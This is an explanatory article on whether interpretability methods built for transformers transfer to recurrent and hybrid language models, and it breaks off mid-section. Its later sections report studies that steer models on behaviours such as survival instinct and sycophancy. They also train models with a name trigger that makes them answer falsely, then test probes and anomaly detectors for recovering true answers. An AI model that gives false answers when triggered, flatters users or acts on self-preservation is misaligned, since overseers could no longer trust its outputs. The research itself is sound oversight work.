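# Whether interpretability insights transfer across changes in AI architecture

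## What would it mean for interpretability knowledge to survive a change of architecture?

Interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network represents and computes internally. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure, rather than a developer, sets the weights by adjusting them over a huge number of examples until the outputs are good. Developers therefore end up with a working system but no description of how it works, which interpretability researchers try to supply. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard for success: people understand a network's decision-making when they know its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach another practical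 goal, such as controlling it.

A network's architecture is the fixed layout of its layers and of how information moves between them. Most of what researchers know about the inside of language models comes from one architecture, the transformer. According to Sharkey and colleagues, the vast majority of work on internal mechanisms studies three families of models. One is image networks, and the other two, BERT-style and GPT-style text models, are both transformers. Future leading models may use a different architecture, and Sharkey and colleagues call it "a somewhat open question" how far the existing findings would carry over. Transfer is the degree to which a method or finding from one kind of model holds, or remains usable, in another.

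### How a transformer continues a sentence

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, called a token. Given the unfinished sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". Many tokens are whole words, but rarer words are split into several tokens. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the surname Dursley, which becomes "D", "urs" and "ley". For simplicity, we treat each of the five words in the Eiffel Tower example as one token.

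The model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. It then passes the five vectors through a stack of layers, each of which changes them. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input. The network uses the same weights for every input, but "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" produce different activations, and much of interpretability consists of working out what those differences mean.

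A transformer layer does not replace the vector at a token position. It adds to it. In the notation of Rai and colleagues, slightly simplified, the vector *h* at one position after layer *l* is

*h*(*l*) = *h*(*l* − 1) + *a*(*l*) + *f*(*l*)

where *a* is the output of the layer's attention part and *f* the output of its feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: at any depth it is simply the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added. Information that one layer writes there stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. The stream is a few hundred numbers wide in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones.

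Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel. At the last token, "in", a head computes a query vector from the residual stream, and it computes a key vector at every position up to and including "in". It multiplies the query with each key to get a score, then converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. It uses those weights to average another set of vectors, the values, and adds the result (after one more multiplication) to the stream at "in". If a head puts a weight of 0.8 on "Tower", most of what it adds to "in" is information that earlier layers gathered at "Tower", which may include the fact that the phrase names a landmark in Paris. Without a step like this, a model would have to predict the next word from "in" alone.

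After the last layer, the model converts the vector at "in" into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities. Attention lets each position access a separate vector for every earlier token. Recurrent models instead compress earlier tokens into a fixed-size state, and hybrid models mix the two kinds of layer. A finding about which earlier token a head attends to may therefore have no direct counterpart in recurrent or hybrid models.

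### Probes, steering, patching and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a piece of information from activations. For example, to build a probe for whether a landmark is in France, a researcher runs the model on many sentences about landmarks, records the vector *h* at the last token of each, and labels each sentence as French or not. Training then finds a vector *w* and a number *b* such that *w*·*h* + *b* is positive for the French cases and negative for the others. If the probe also succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues point out that probes detect correlations in the activations, not causes.

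A steering vector is a direction in activation space that researchers use to change a model's output. To make one, they collect activations from two sets of text, say one about France and one about Italy, average each set, and subtract the second average from the first. If the vector captures the intended difference, adding it to the residual stream while the model processes some other text should push the output towards France.

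Activation patching, the standard tool for locating information in a model, replaces an internal activation with one from another input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) illustrates the method with three runs. The clean run processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores the activations. The corrupted run processes "The Colosseum is in", for which the right answer is "Rome". The patched run processes the Colosseum sentence again, but with one component's activation replaced by its stored value from the clean run. The usual measure is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". If patching raises this difference, the component carried information that distinguishes the two sentences. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for non-experts, explains that if nothing changes, the relevant information was elsewhere. Repeating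 the patch across layers and positions shows where the answer comes from, although the 2023 study found that the results are sensitive to the details of the procedure.

Sparse autoencoders address a different problem, which is that single neurons rarely have single meanings. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The paper explains this by superposition, in which the network spreads a feature (a pattern in its activations that stands for something recognisable) over many neurons and so can represent more features than it has neurons. This is possible because a space of *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at exact right angles to each other but exponentially many that are almost at right angles, and the overlaps do little harm as long as few features are active at once.

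A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the packing. Its encoder takes an activation vector *x* and computes a strength *f* for each entry in a large dictionary of candidate features, setting negative values to zero. Its decoder gives every entry a direction *d* and rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Training penalises both the error in this reconstruction and the sum of the strengths. The second penalty, called the sparsity penalty, drives most strengths to zero, so only a handful of features account for each activation. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) used dictionaries of 24,576 features for activations of 768 numbers. On the last token of the running example, one might hope to find a feature for France and another for landmarks. The decomposition loses some information. In an experiment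 cited by Sharkey and colleagues, replacing activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features made the model's predictions only as good as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the computation.

### Five kinds of interpretability knowledge

Sharkey and colleagues separate the transfer of methods from the transfer of conclusions. A finer division is useful because "conclusions" covers things that could transfer to very different degrees. A research group that has spent years on transformers has acquired methods, general concepts, knowledge of particular features, knowledge of particular mechanisms, and trained artefacts.

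A method such as patching or probing transfers if researchers can carry it out on the new architecture and the results are correct. Carrying it out is often the easier part, since every neural network has activations that researchers can record or overwrite. To show that the results are correct, they need cases where they can check them another way. For example, if patching suggests that one component of a recurrent model retrieves "Paris" when given "Eiffel Tower", disabling that component should damage the model's recall of the city. Some methods need adaptation even within transformers. According to Sharkey and colleagues, it is not obvious how to apply sparse autoencoders to information spread across several attention heads.

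General concepts, such as superposition and the linear representation hypothesis, are statements about how networks work at large. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space and the intensity of a concept as the distance along its direction. A general concept transfers if the same statement describes the new network. Evidence that superposition transfers would be finding more distinct, working feature directions than the activations have dimensions. For linearity, the evidence would be that linear probes and steering vectors succeed. A general concept can also survive in a weakened form. Sharkey and colleagues report that the strong claim that networks represent all concepts linearly is already false for some models. The weaker claim that networks represent some concepts linearly has a good deal of support.

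A particular feature survives if the new model has a pattern that responds to the same things and does the same job. Researchers usually check this by running both models on the same text and looking for pairs of features that are active on the same tokens. Correlation alone is weak evidence. Olah and colleagues give the example of a fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector, which would be active on many of the same pictures but are importantly different features. Even a true match may not affect the output. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a comparison of representations across language models, warns of shared features that have no causal role. A convincing demonstration therefore also requires amplifying or removing the matched feature in each model and checking whether the outputs change in the same way.

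A mechanism, or circuit, is the set of steps and components by which a model produces a given behaviour. The best-known example is induction, which means continuing a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. Given the text "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", a model should predict "urs". Elhage and colleagues traced this in small transformers to two attention heads. The earlier head marks each token with the identity of the one before it, so the position of "urs" records that it follows "D". When "D" comes up again, the later head finds that position and raises the logit of "urs".

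A recurrent model may have no attention heads at all, so it is not obvious what having "the same" mechanism would amount to. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five respects in which mechanisms in two models can correspond:

- function, or what the components do;
- position, such as early or late layers;
- development, or the stage of training at which they form;
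- relations to other components;
- configuration, or the region of weight space they occupy.

Trott's account requires only a match in function, and the other four criteria strengthen the case. He tested two of those four, timing and location, on attention heads that look at the immediately preceding token in the Pythia family of transformers, using nine training runs at each of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The heads formed at nearly the same stage in all the models, after about a thousand training steps or two billion tokens, and one curve fitted to all the models explained 95 percent of the variation. This agreement on timing was among models that share an architecture and training data. The layer in which the heads formed varied much more. Trott measured where the heads directed their attention but not how this affected the models' predictions, so the result does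 not establish the functional match that his account requires.

If the abstract recipe (mark each token with its predecessor, then look up the match) carries over to a new architecture, it should correctly predict what patching will do there, whichever parts implement it. A stricter check is to extract the circuit believed responsible for a behaviour and test whether it still accounts for that behaviour on different data. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) applied this check to variants of the same task, such as active and passive wordings. Each variant's circuit worked on the other in only 43 of 136 pairs; in 7 pairs neither circuit did, and in the rest only one did. If rewording a task can be enough to break a circuit, then a circuit's failure in a new model may reflect how narrow the original finding was rather than the change of architecture.

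Trained artefacts, such as a feature dictionary, a probe's weights or a steering vector, are what a method produces when applied to one model. They are the least likely of the five to transfer. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. The coordinates therefore have no fixed meaning, and a direction that represents France in one model is an arbitrary direction in another. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that write code, notes that the features in two models' dictionaries likewise have no correspondence given in advance. An artefact would transfer if it worked in the new model either unchanged or after a translation that takes little compute to fit, such as a linear map between the two activation spaces. Researchers could test this by comparing the translated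 probe or steering vector with one built from scratch for the new model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a survey, lists as an open problem the conditions under which steering vectors transfer between models.

### Two tests of transfer

So far the test has been whether an old finding holds in the new model, but we can also test whether the new model takes less work to understand because we know the finding. If the only way to confirm that a recurrent model has an induction mechanism is to repeat the entire original investigation, the finding holds but hasn't saved any work. However, a team that knows how transformers handle repeated sequences also knows which prompts to write and which intermediate step to look for. This can shorten the work considerably, even if the new model turns out to do something different.

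The observations described above can show whether a finding holds. To measure how much work it saves, we have to compare the labour or computation needed with and without the old knowledge. This matters because much of the detailed work was done on toy or small models in the expectation that it would apply to large ones. Rai and colleagues write that if features and circuits do not recur, each model and each task will need a great deal of independent effort. Some of that effort is computation, since a sparse autoencoder typically has more parameters than the layer it analyses, and a full account of a new model would need one for every layer.

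If software could quickly find the circuits of any new model, researchers would not need to extrapolate from old ones. Trott replies to this objection that a theory of which models share mechanisms would itself be a mark of scientific progress, and that researchers would still need a vocabulary to make sense of the automated results. Both replies seem right, but they only defend the scientific value of generalisation. An old finding would still save less work as it became easier to analyse new models from scratch. A better reply to that point is that automated analysis is itself a method built and validated on transformers, so it has to transfer to a new architecture before it can make extrapolation unnecessary there.

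### The universality hypothesis

The idea that findings about features and mechanisms should carry over is called the universality hypothesis. Olah and colleagues stated it in 2020 as the last of three "speculative claims" about neural networks: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They acknowledged that their evidence was anecdotal. They had found two kinds of low-level feature, detectors for curves and detectors for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, in several image networks of different design, including AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. To confirm the hypothesis properly, they wrote, researchers would need to show that the same features, and not merely correlated ones, form in many models, and then that the same pattern of weights connects them.

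The hypothesis covers only features and mechanisms, not other kinds of knowledge. Patching could work on two networks that have no circuit in common. One network's dictionary could also be useless for another without translation, even if both networks had learned identical features. "Across models" is also ambiguous. Wang and colleagues distinguish universality across training settings, model sizes, architectures, and languages or modalities (text and images, for example), and a result about one of these need not extend to the rest. They expected models with different architectures to fall somewhere between being identical and using wholly different algorithms.

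Olah and colleagues also considered what each outcome would mean for research. If universality is true in the strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and refer to it when studying each new model. If it is mostly false, they would have to focus on a few particularly important models and hope that these stop changing every year. If the truth is in between, some lessons would transfer, but researchers would have to relearn others.

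Interpretability findings that do not transfer to a new architecture lose much of their value for making later systems safe. But the failure to transfer also has a safety benefit, because developers who switch architectures can no longer use those findings to make AI systems more powerful. This limits capabilities spillover, the help that safety research gives to such developers.

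## How are language models moving away from the standard transformer?

Most architectural changes so far have been to attention. Attention requires more computation as texts get longer, so developers have replaced many attention layers with recurrent ones or restricted attention to nearby tokens. They have also changed how models encode the order of tokens and, more recently, modified the residual stream.

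### From attention to a state of fixed size

With a query *q*ₜ at position *t*, and keys *k*ᵢ and values *v*ᵢ at the positions *i* up to *t*, the output of an attention head is

*o*ₜ = *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*ₜ*v*ₜ, with *w*ᵢ proportional to exp(*q*ₜ·*k*ᵢ / √*d*)

Here *d* is the number of entries in a key, and the weights sum to one. This way of turning scores into weights is called softmax, so researchers call the standard design softmax attention. The model needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens to generate the next one, so it stores them in a key-value cache, which grows with every token. The head also compares each new token with every earlier one, so the total computation grows with the square of the text's length.

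A recurrent layer keeps only a state *h* of fixed size. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, write the update for state space models such as Mamba as

*h*ₜ = *A*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *B*ₜ*x*ₜ,  *y*ₜ = *C*ₜ*h*ₜ

where *x*ₜ is the layer's input at position *t* and *y*ₜ its output. *A*ₜ determines how much of the old state remains, *B*ₜ what the layer adds, and *C*ₜ what it reads out. The state is no larger after a million tokens than after ten, but the layer has no separate record of any earlier token.

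Linear attention connects the two designs. It drops the exponential and uses the raw score *k*ᵢ·*q*ₜ as the weight. The output is then the sum of the terms *v*ᵢ(*k*ᵢ·*q*ₜ), which equals (*v*₁*k*₁ᵀ + … + *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ)*q*ₜ. Each *v*ᵢ*k*ᵢᵀ is a matrix that links one key to one value. The sum in parentheses does not depend on the query, so the layer can keep it as a running total *S*ₜ and discard the individual keys and values. Softmax attention cannot do this because the exponential of *q*ₜ·*k*ᵢ does not split into one part for the query and another for the key.

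The running total has limited room. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, point out that it can hold only as many fully separate (orthogonal) keys as a key has entries. After that, the stored associations interfere with each other. Later designs differ mainly in how they make room:

| Design | Update of the state | Effect on what the state already holds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | *S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ | None |
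| Mamba-2 | *S*ₜ = αₜ*S*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ | Everything shrinks by the same factor |
| DeltaNet | *S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁(*I* − βₜ*k*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ) + βₜ*v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ | The new value partly overwrites the old value for the same key |
| Gated DeltaNet | *S*ₜ = αₜ*S*ₜ₋₁(*I* − βₜ*k*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ) + βₜ*v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ | Both of the above |
| Kimi Delta Attention | *S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁*D*ₜ(*I* − βₜ*k*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ) + βₜ*v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ | As in Gated DeltaNet, but each key dimension shrinks at its own rate |

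All five have the form *h*ₜ = *A*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *B*ₜ*x*ₜ. Whatever multiplies *S*ₜ₋₁ corresponds to *A*ₜ, and the last term is what the layer adds. The layer computes αₜ and βₜ, which lie between 0 and 1, from the current token. *I* is the identity matrix, and *D*ₜ is a diagonal matrix of separate decay rates. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) notes that Kimi Delta Attention reduces to Gated DeltaNet if these rates are all equal.

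Suppose a text puts a meeting in room 4 and later moves it to room 7, and the layer uses the same key, a vector of length one, both times. Under linear attention, a query that matches the key returns the sum of the two values. The delta rule first looks up the value stored under the key, then adds a fraction βₜ of the difference between the new value and the old. With βₜ = 0.9, the same query returns a mix of 90% room 7 and 10% room 4. Mamba-2 can shrink the old value too, but only by shrinking everything else in the state. The delta rule edits one association at a time, so it cannot quickly clear the state when the subject changes. Gated DeltaNet can both edit a single association and quickly clear the state.

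This reduces the loss of information but doesn't eliminate it. Yang and colleagues trained models of 1.3 billion parameters and tested whether they could find a number hidden in irrelevant text. With about 1,000 tokens of text, Gated DeltaNet succeeded every time and Mamba-2 almost every time. With about 8,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet's accuracy fell to 29.6 percent and Mamba-2's to 17.0 percent.

### The short convolution

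Mamba layers contain another part that standard transformers lack. Before information reaches the state, a short convolution mixes each token's vector with those of the few tokens before it. With a width of four, which *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B Architecture*, a diagram of one recent hybrid, gives for its recurrent layers, the operation on each entry of the vector is

*x̃*ₜ = *c*₀*x*ₜ + *c*₁*x*ₜ₋₁ + *c*₂*x*ₜ₋₂ + *c*₃*x*ₜ₋₃

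Training sets the coefficients *c*, which stay the same for every text. Gated DeltaNet also has this part. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) places it directly after the layer computes its queries, keys and values.

The convolution is small, but it lets a model move information between neighbouring tokens without using attention or the recurrent state. In the earlier example of induction, one attention head marked "urs" with the preceding token "D", and a head in a later layer looked up that mark. A convolution could put "D" into the key at "urs" directly, so a single recurrent layer could, in principle, do the work of both heads. A researcher who patches only the recurrent state could miss the convolution's role.

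### Hybrid models and their memory

Developers usually keep some full attention layers because a fixed state loses details. According to its model card, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B has eight groups of four layers. Each group has three recurrent layers, called Gated DeltaNet layers, followed by one attention layer, for a total of 24 recurrent layers and 8 attention layers.

We can calculate the model's memory use for a text of any length from the card, assuming two bytes per number. An attention layer stores four keys and four values per token, each with 256 entries. These 2,048 numbers take up 4 KiB (4,096 bytes). The eight attention layers together add 32 KiB per token. If all 32 layers used attention, they would add 128 KiB. A Gated DeltaNet layer stores 32 state matrices of 128 by 128 entries, which take up 1 MiB (about a million bytes) however long the text is. Together, the 24 recurrent layers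 of this kind take up 24 MiB.

| Tokens of text | Memory if all 32 layers used attention | Memory with 8 attention and 24 recurrent layers |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 32 MiB | 32 MiB |
| 4,096 | 512 MiB | 152 MiB |
| 32,768 | 4,096 MiB | 1,048 MiB |
| 262,144 | 32,768 MiB | 8,216 MiB |

The hybrid saves no memory at 256 tokens, but at 262,144 tokens, the longest text it handles without extension, it needs about a quarter of the memory. Granite-4.0-H, IBM's hybrid, uses attention in a smaller share of its layers. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) studied two versions, each with 4 attention layers and 36 Mamba-2 layers. The part of their memory that grows with the length of the text is therefore a tenth of what 40 attention layers of the same size would need.

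Actual savings also depend on what else the developer changes. Chen and colleagues compared hybrids with standard models from the same developer and found that the cache per token was 5.0 times smaller for Granite and 10.7 times smaller for Qwen3-Next, an earlier Qwen hybrid. Neither ratio matches what the share of attention layers alone would produce, which suggests that the paired models also differ in other ways.

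Saving memory this way makes the model harder to interpret. In an attention layer, a researcher can read how much weight each earlier token gets, or delete one token's key and value and see what changes. Neither was possible in the Gated DeltaNet layers of Qwen3.5-2B when *TokenGate* (2026), which speeds up models by discarding unimportant tokens, was adapted to that model. Those layers have no attention weights, and their state merges all tokens into one matrix from which the method cannot remove a single token. Three of every four layers in Qwen3.5-9B have the same limitation.

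### Encoding the order of tokens

The score *q*·*k* depends only on what the two vectors contain, so attention needs some other source of information about word order. Most recent transformers use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of entries in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. If *R*(*a*) is a rotation by the angle *a*, the score between a query at position *m* and a key at position *n* is, for one pair of entries,

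(*R*(*m*θ)*q*)·(*R*(*n*θ)*k*) = *q*·*R*((*n* − *m*)θ)*k*

The result depends on the distance between the tokens, not on their positions in the text. Each pair of dimensions rotates at its own speed θ. Fast pairs distinguish nearby tokens, while slow pairs capture long distances.

Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 apply RoPE in every layer. Other developers now vary attention range and positional encoding between layers, as *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) documents. In Command R7B, three in four layers are local, meaning that each token attends only to a window of 4,096 tokens, and only these layers use RoPE. The remaining layers attend to the whole text without positional encoding, a design known as NoPE. Google's Gemma 4 has four or five local layers for each global one, depending on model size. It uses ordinary RoPE in the local layers and a partial version in the global ones, which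 leaves some entries unrotated. Enouen and Galhotra find that such choices affect how models retrieve information from the text, even though every layer still uses attention.

Developers of hybrid models have not settled on whether to use positional encoding. Kimi K3, a hybrid from the Chinese company Moonshot, uses none in any layer, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. This can work because recurrent layers process tokens in order. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports that removing the positional encoding RoPE from the attention layers of the team's hybrid made little difference during pretraining. But after later training, the version without RoPE much more often failed to stop generating text, so the team kept RoPE.

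### Adoption since 2024

Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer in 2017, and two early hybrid models, RecurrentGemma and Jamba, were released in 2024. According to Michalak and Abreu (2025) in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, RecurrentGemma repeats a pattern of two recurrent layers and one local attention layer, while Jamba has one global attention layer in every eight. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H, Granite-4.0-H and Moonshot's Kimi Linear followed in 2025. Chen and colleagues report that fewer than one in twelve of Nemotron-H's layers are attention layers.

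*Kimi Linear* reports that its hybrid outperformed full attention under fair comparisons on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning, so efficiency was no longer the only argument for the design. A comparison later published by the Qwen Team points the same way. The team trained three models of 25 billion parameters on 480 billion tokens each. One had full attention in every layer, while the other two had it in one layer of every four and used either local attention or Gated DeltaNet in the rest. Average scores on nine benchmarks were 49.9 percent for full attention, 51.2 percent for the local attention hybrid and 53.8 percent for the Gated DeltaNet hybrid. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid beat full attention on every benchmark except one coding test. The team notes that the results do not isolate which component caused the improvement.

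In 2026, hybrids spread to main product lines and much larger models. Qwen3.5 came out in February, according to ApX, a site that lists model specifications. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and is built on Kimi Delta Attention, according to the launch announcement (Kimi, 2026), and its model card lists 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers and 24 attention layers. In August, the Qwen Team described Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which again has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer. Gemma 4, also released in 2026, is still a transformer because its local layers use attention.

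Two November releases also combine recurrent layers with attention. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on November 4, keeps all 69 recurrent layers, but in the other 24 each token now attends to at most 2,048 selected positions instead of the whole text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a hybrid with three Kimi Delta Attention layers for every full attention layer. Its developers chose Kimi Delta Attention, which is recurrent, after it improved mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points over Gated DeltaNet in smaller test models.

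### Replacement or gradual change?

Models with three recurrent layers for every attention layer are becoming common. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training such models, reports that three teams arrived at this ratio independently, and that using more attention wastes memory while using less damages recall. Teams that publish their designs can copy each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Chen and colleagues surveyed 140 architectures released between July 2023 and May 2026 and counted 61 hybrids, with a median attention share of one layer in six. They sorted models by their share of global attention layers, so some of the 61 may use local attention rather than recurrence in their other layers. They also caution that the trend does not prove that the field is adopting hybrids for their abilities, because lower running costs would explain it equally well.

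The change is gradual if you look at individual parts. Hybrids still turn tokens into vectors, pass them through a stack of layers with feed-forward parts, and keep some attention. But a product line can change a lot in one generation. Qwen3.5 uses attention in only a quarter of its layers, down from every layer in Qwen3. *What Broke & Why* reports that removing Qwen3.5's recurrent layers multiplies perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by more than 35,000, compared with about 82 for removing its attention layers. The model has three times as many recurrent layers, so these figures don't give a layer-for-layer comparison, but an account of Qwen3.5 that covered only its attention heads would leave out most of what the model depends on.

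The first hybrids left the residual stream alone, but newer models are changing it too. Probes and sparse autoencoders often read this stream, which in a standard transformer is a single vector at each position. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next widens the stream to four parallel branches, and each layer reads them through a gate that adjusts every entry separately. Kimi K3 uses Attention Residuals, which let each layer weight the outputs of earlier layers instead of receiving their plain sum. Raschka reports that this adds about 4 percent to training costs and 2 percent to the cost of running the model, and brings small but consistent improvements. These changes may matter as much for interpretability as recurrence does, because a researcher who wants to train a probe on layer 20 of such a model must first decide which vector to record.

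Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models, because the leading developers of closed models publish little about their architectures. Moonshot said at launch that Kimi K3 still trailed two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in overall performance. The most capable systems may be hybrids, ordinary transformers or something else, and outside researchers have no reliable way to find out.

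## Do analysis methods built for transformers work on recurrent models?

In early 2024, researchers began applying analysis methods built for transformers to the new recurrent language models, mainly Mamba and RWKV, the latter of which uses a form of linear attention. Methods that only read or change the residual stream needed almost no modification. Methods aimed at a particular component, such as an attention head, took more work to adapt, and some became less precise.

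In *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025) tested three simpler methods on recurrent neural networks (RNNs): steering vectors, the tuned lens, and probes on models that had learned to give false answers.

### Steering

Paulo and colleagues compared two pairs of models. Mamba and the transformer BTLM have about 3 billion parameters each and were trained on the same text, so differences between them are less likely to come from the data. RWKV-v5 and Llama 2, a transformer from Meta, have 7 billion parameters each. Each test question offered two answers, A and B, one of which showed a particular behaviour. The seven behaviours included hallucination, refusal, survival instinct and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

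For each behaviour, the researchers made a steering vector by contrasting activations at the answer letter for answers that showed the behaviour with those for answers that did not. They multiplied the vector by a number, usually between −3 and 3, and added it to the residual stream. Then they measured how the probability of the behaviour changed and reported the largest effect in any layer.

Steering changed the probability by at most about 0.15 in Mamba, for survival instinct, and 0.2 in BTLM, for hallucination. It had little or no effect on sycophancy and refusal. Among the larger models, steering had a smaller effect on RWKV than on Llama 2 for some behaviours, but a more consistent one. In Llama 2, a larger multiplier did not always produce a larger effect.

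The steering vectors differed in length because activations differ in size between models, so the same multiplier can be a strong intervention in one model and a weak one in another. The experiment shows that steering works in both architectures, but not which is easier to steer.

### Steering through the recurrent state

Researchers can also intervene on a recurrent model's state, which transformers lack. Paulo and colleagues made a second steering vector in the same way, but from the recurrent states instead of the residual stream. They added this vector to the state, a method they call "state steering".

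Adding a vector to the state once can have a lasting effect because of the recurrence *h*ₜ = *A*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *B*ₜ*x*ₜ. If a researcher adds *v* to the state at token *t*, the next state contains an extra *A*ₜ₊₁*v*, and the one after that an extra *A*ₜ₊₂*A*ₜ₊₁*v*. The effect lasts until the *A* factors shrink it away. With ordinary steering, researchers usually add the vector again at every generated token.

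In one demonstration, the researchers subtracted RWKV's state for "Write in English" from its state for "Use French". They added half the difference to the model's state just before it answered a request for a story about dogs, and it wrote the story in French. A vector made from instructions to write about hate and about love produced a story about sullen, unfriendly dogs. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the method works.

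On the multiple-choice questions, state steering worked in both Mamba and RWKV. Combining it with ordinary steering usually increased the effect slightly, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. One likely reason is that ordinary steering already alters the state, since each layer computes its state from the residual stream. Paulo and colleagues had expected the compressed state to make recurrent models easier to steer than transformers, but the small extra effect only weakly supports this.

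### The tuned lens

A transformer converts the residual stream into scores for the next token only after its last layer. The logit lens applies this final conversion early:

LogitLens(*h*) = LayerNorm(*h*)*W*

LayerNorm rescales the vector *h*, and *W* is the matrix that turns it into one score per token. Applied halfway through the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", the lens might already give "Paris" a high score. But middle layers may represent a prediction in a form that the final conversion cannot read. The tuned lens therefore learns a correction for each layer, a matrix *T* and a vector *b*:

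TunedLens(*h*) = LogitLens(*Th* + *b*)

Training adjusts *T* and *b* so that the early prediction matches the model's final one as closely as possible. Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for three Mamba models, with 790 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and for an RWKV model with 3 billion. As in transformers, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth.

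Mamba differed in its earliest layers, where the lens returned the input token instead of a guess about the next one. Mamba uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into scores, so an almost unchanged input vector decodes to the input token. The extended version of the study, *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024), also found that the tuned lens predicted text less well in Mamba than in RWKV and Pythia at the same relative depth. Paulo and colleagues suspect that the shared matrix is the cause here too. Transformers can also use one matrix for both steps, so the difference may have nothing to do with recurrence.

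### Probes on models that answer falsely

The last experiment tested whether a probe can find the correct answer inside a model that gives a wrong one. The researchers made eleven versions each of Mamba and BTLM, one per task. Each version learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared. The researchers then trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". This imitates a situation in which people can check a model's answers to easy questions but not to hard ones.

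They also built an anomaly detector to tell hard Bob questions from hard Alice questions. It combines the probe outputs from all layers, learns their usual pattern on easy Alice questions, and measures how far a new example departs from that pattern.

The table gives average scores. A score is the chance that the method ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect method gets 1.

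| Probing method | Finding the correct answer: Mamba | Finding the correct answer: transformer | Detecting Bob questions: Mamba | Detecting Bob questions: transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
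| Contrast-consistent search | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Contrastive representation clustering | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Two entries differ from the study's own summary. The entry for the transformer with logistic regression on contrast pairs is 0.71 (0.52 in the summary), and the entry for Mamba's detector with linear discriminant analysis is 0.79 (0.82 in the summary). Both entries are averages of the task-by-task scores in the extended version.

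With every method the researchers used, the probes did slightly better on Mamba than on the transformer, and the anomaly detectors did slightly worse. Much of Mamba's advantage in probing may come from a few tasks. With logistic regression, the score on multiplication was 0.83 for Mamba and 0.48 for the transformer. Without that task, the averages are 0.75 and 0.71. On modular addition and squaring, the probes scored close to chance on both models. The results are good evidence that probes work on Mamba. But they come from one pair of models, and the researchers did not repeat the probing experiment on RWKV, so they are weak evidence about whether recurrence makes a model easier or harder to probe.

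### Why these methods carried over

Steering, lenses and probes all use the residual stream, which Mamba and RWKV also have. In every one of these models, a layer computes

*h*(*l* + 1) = *h*(*l*) + *F*(*h*(*l*))

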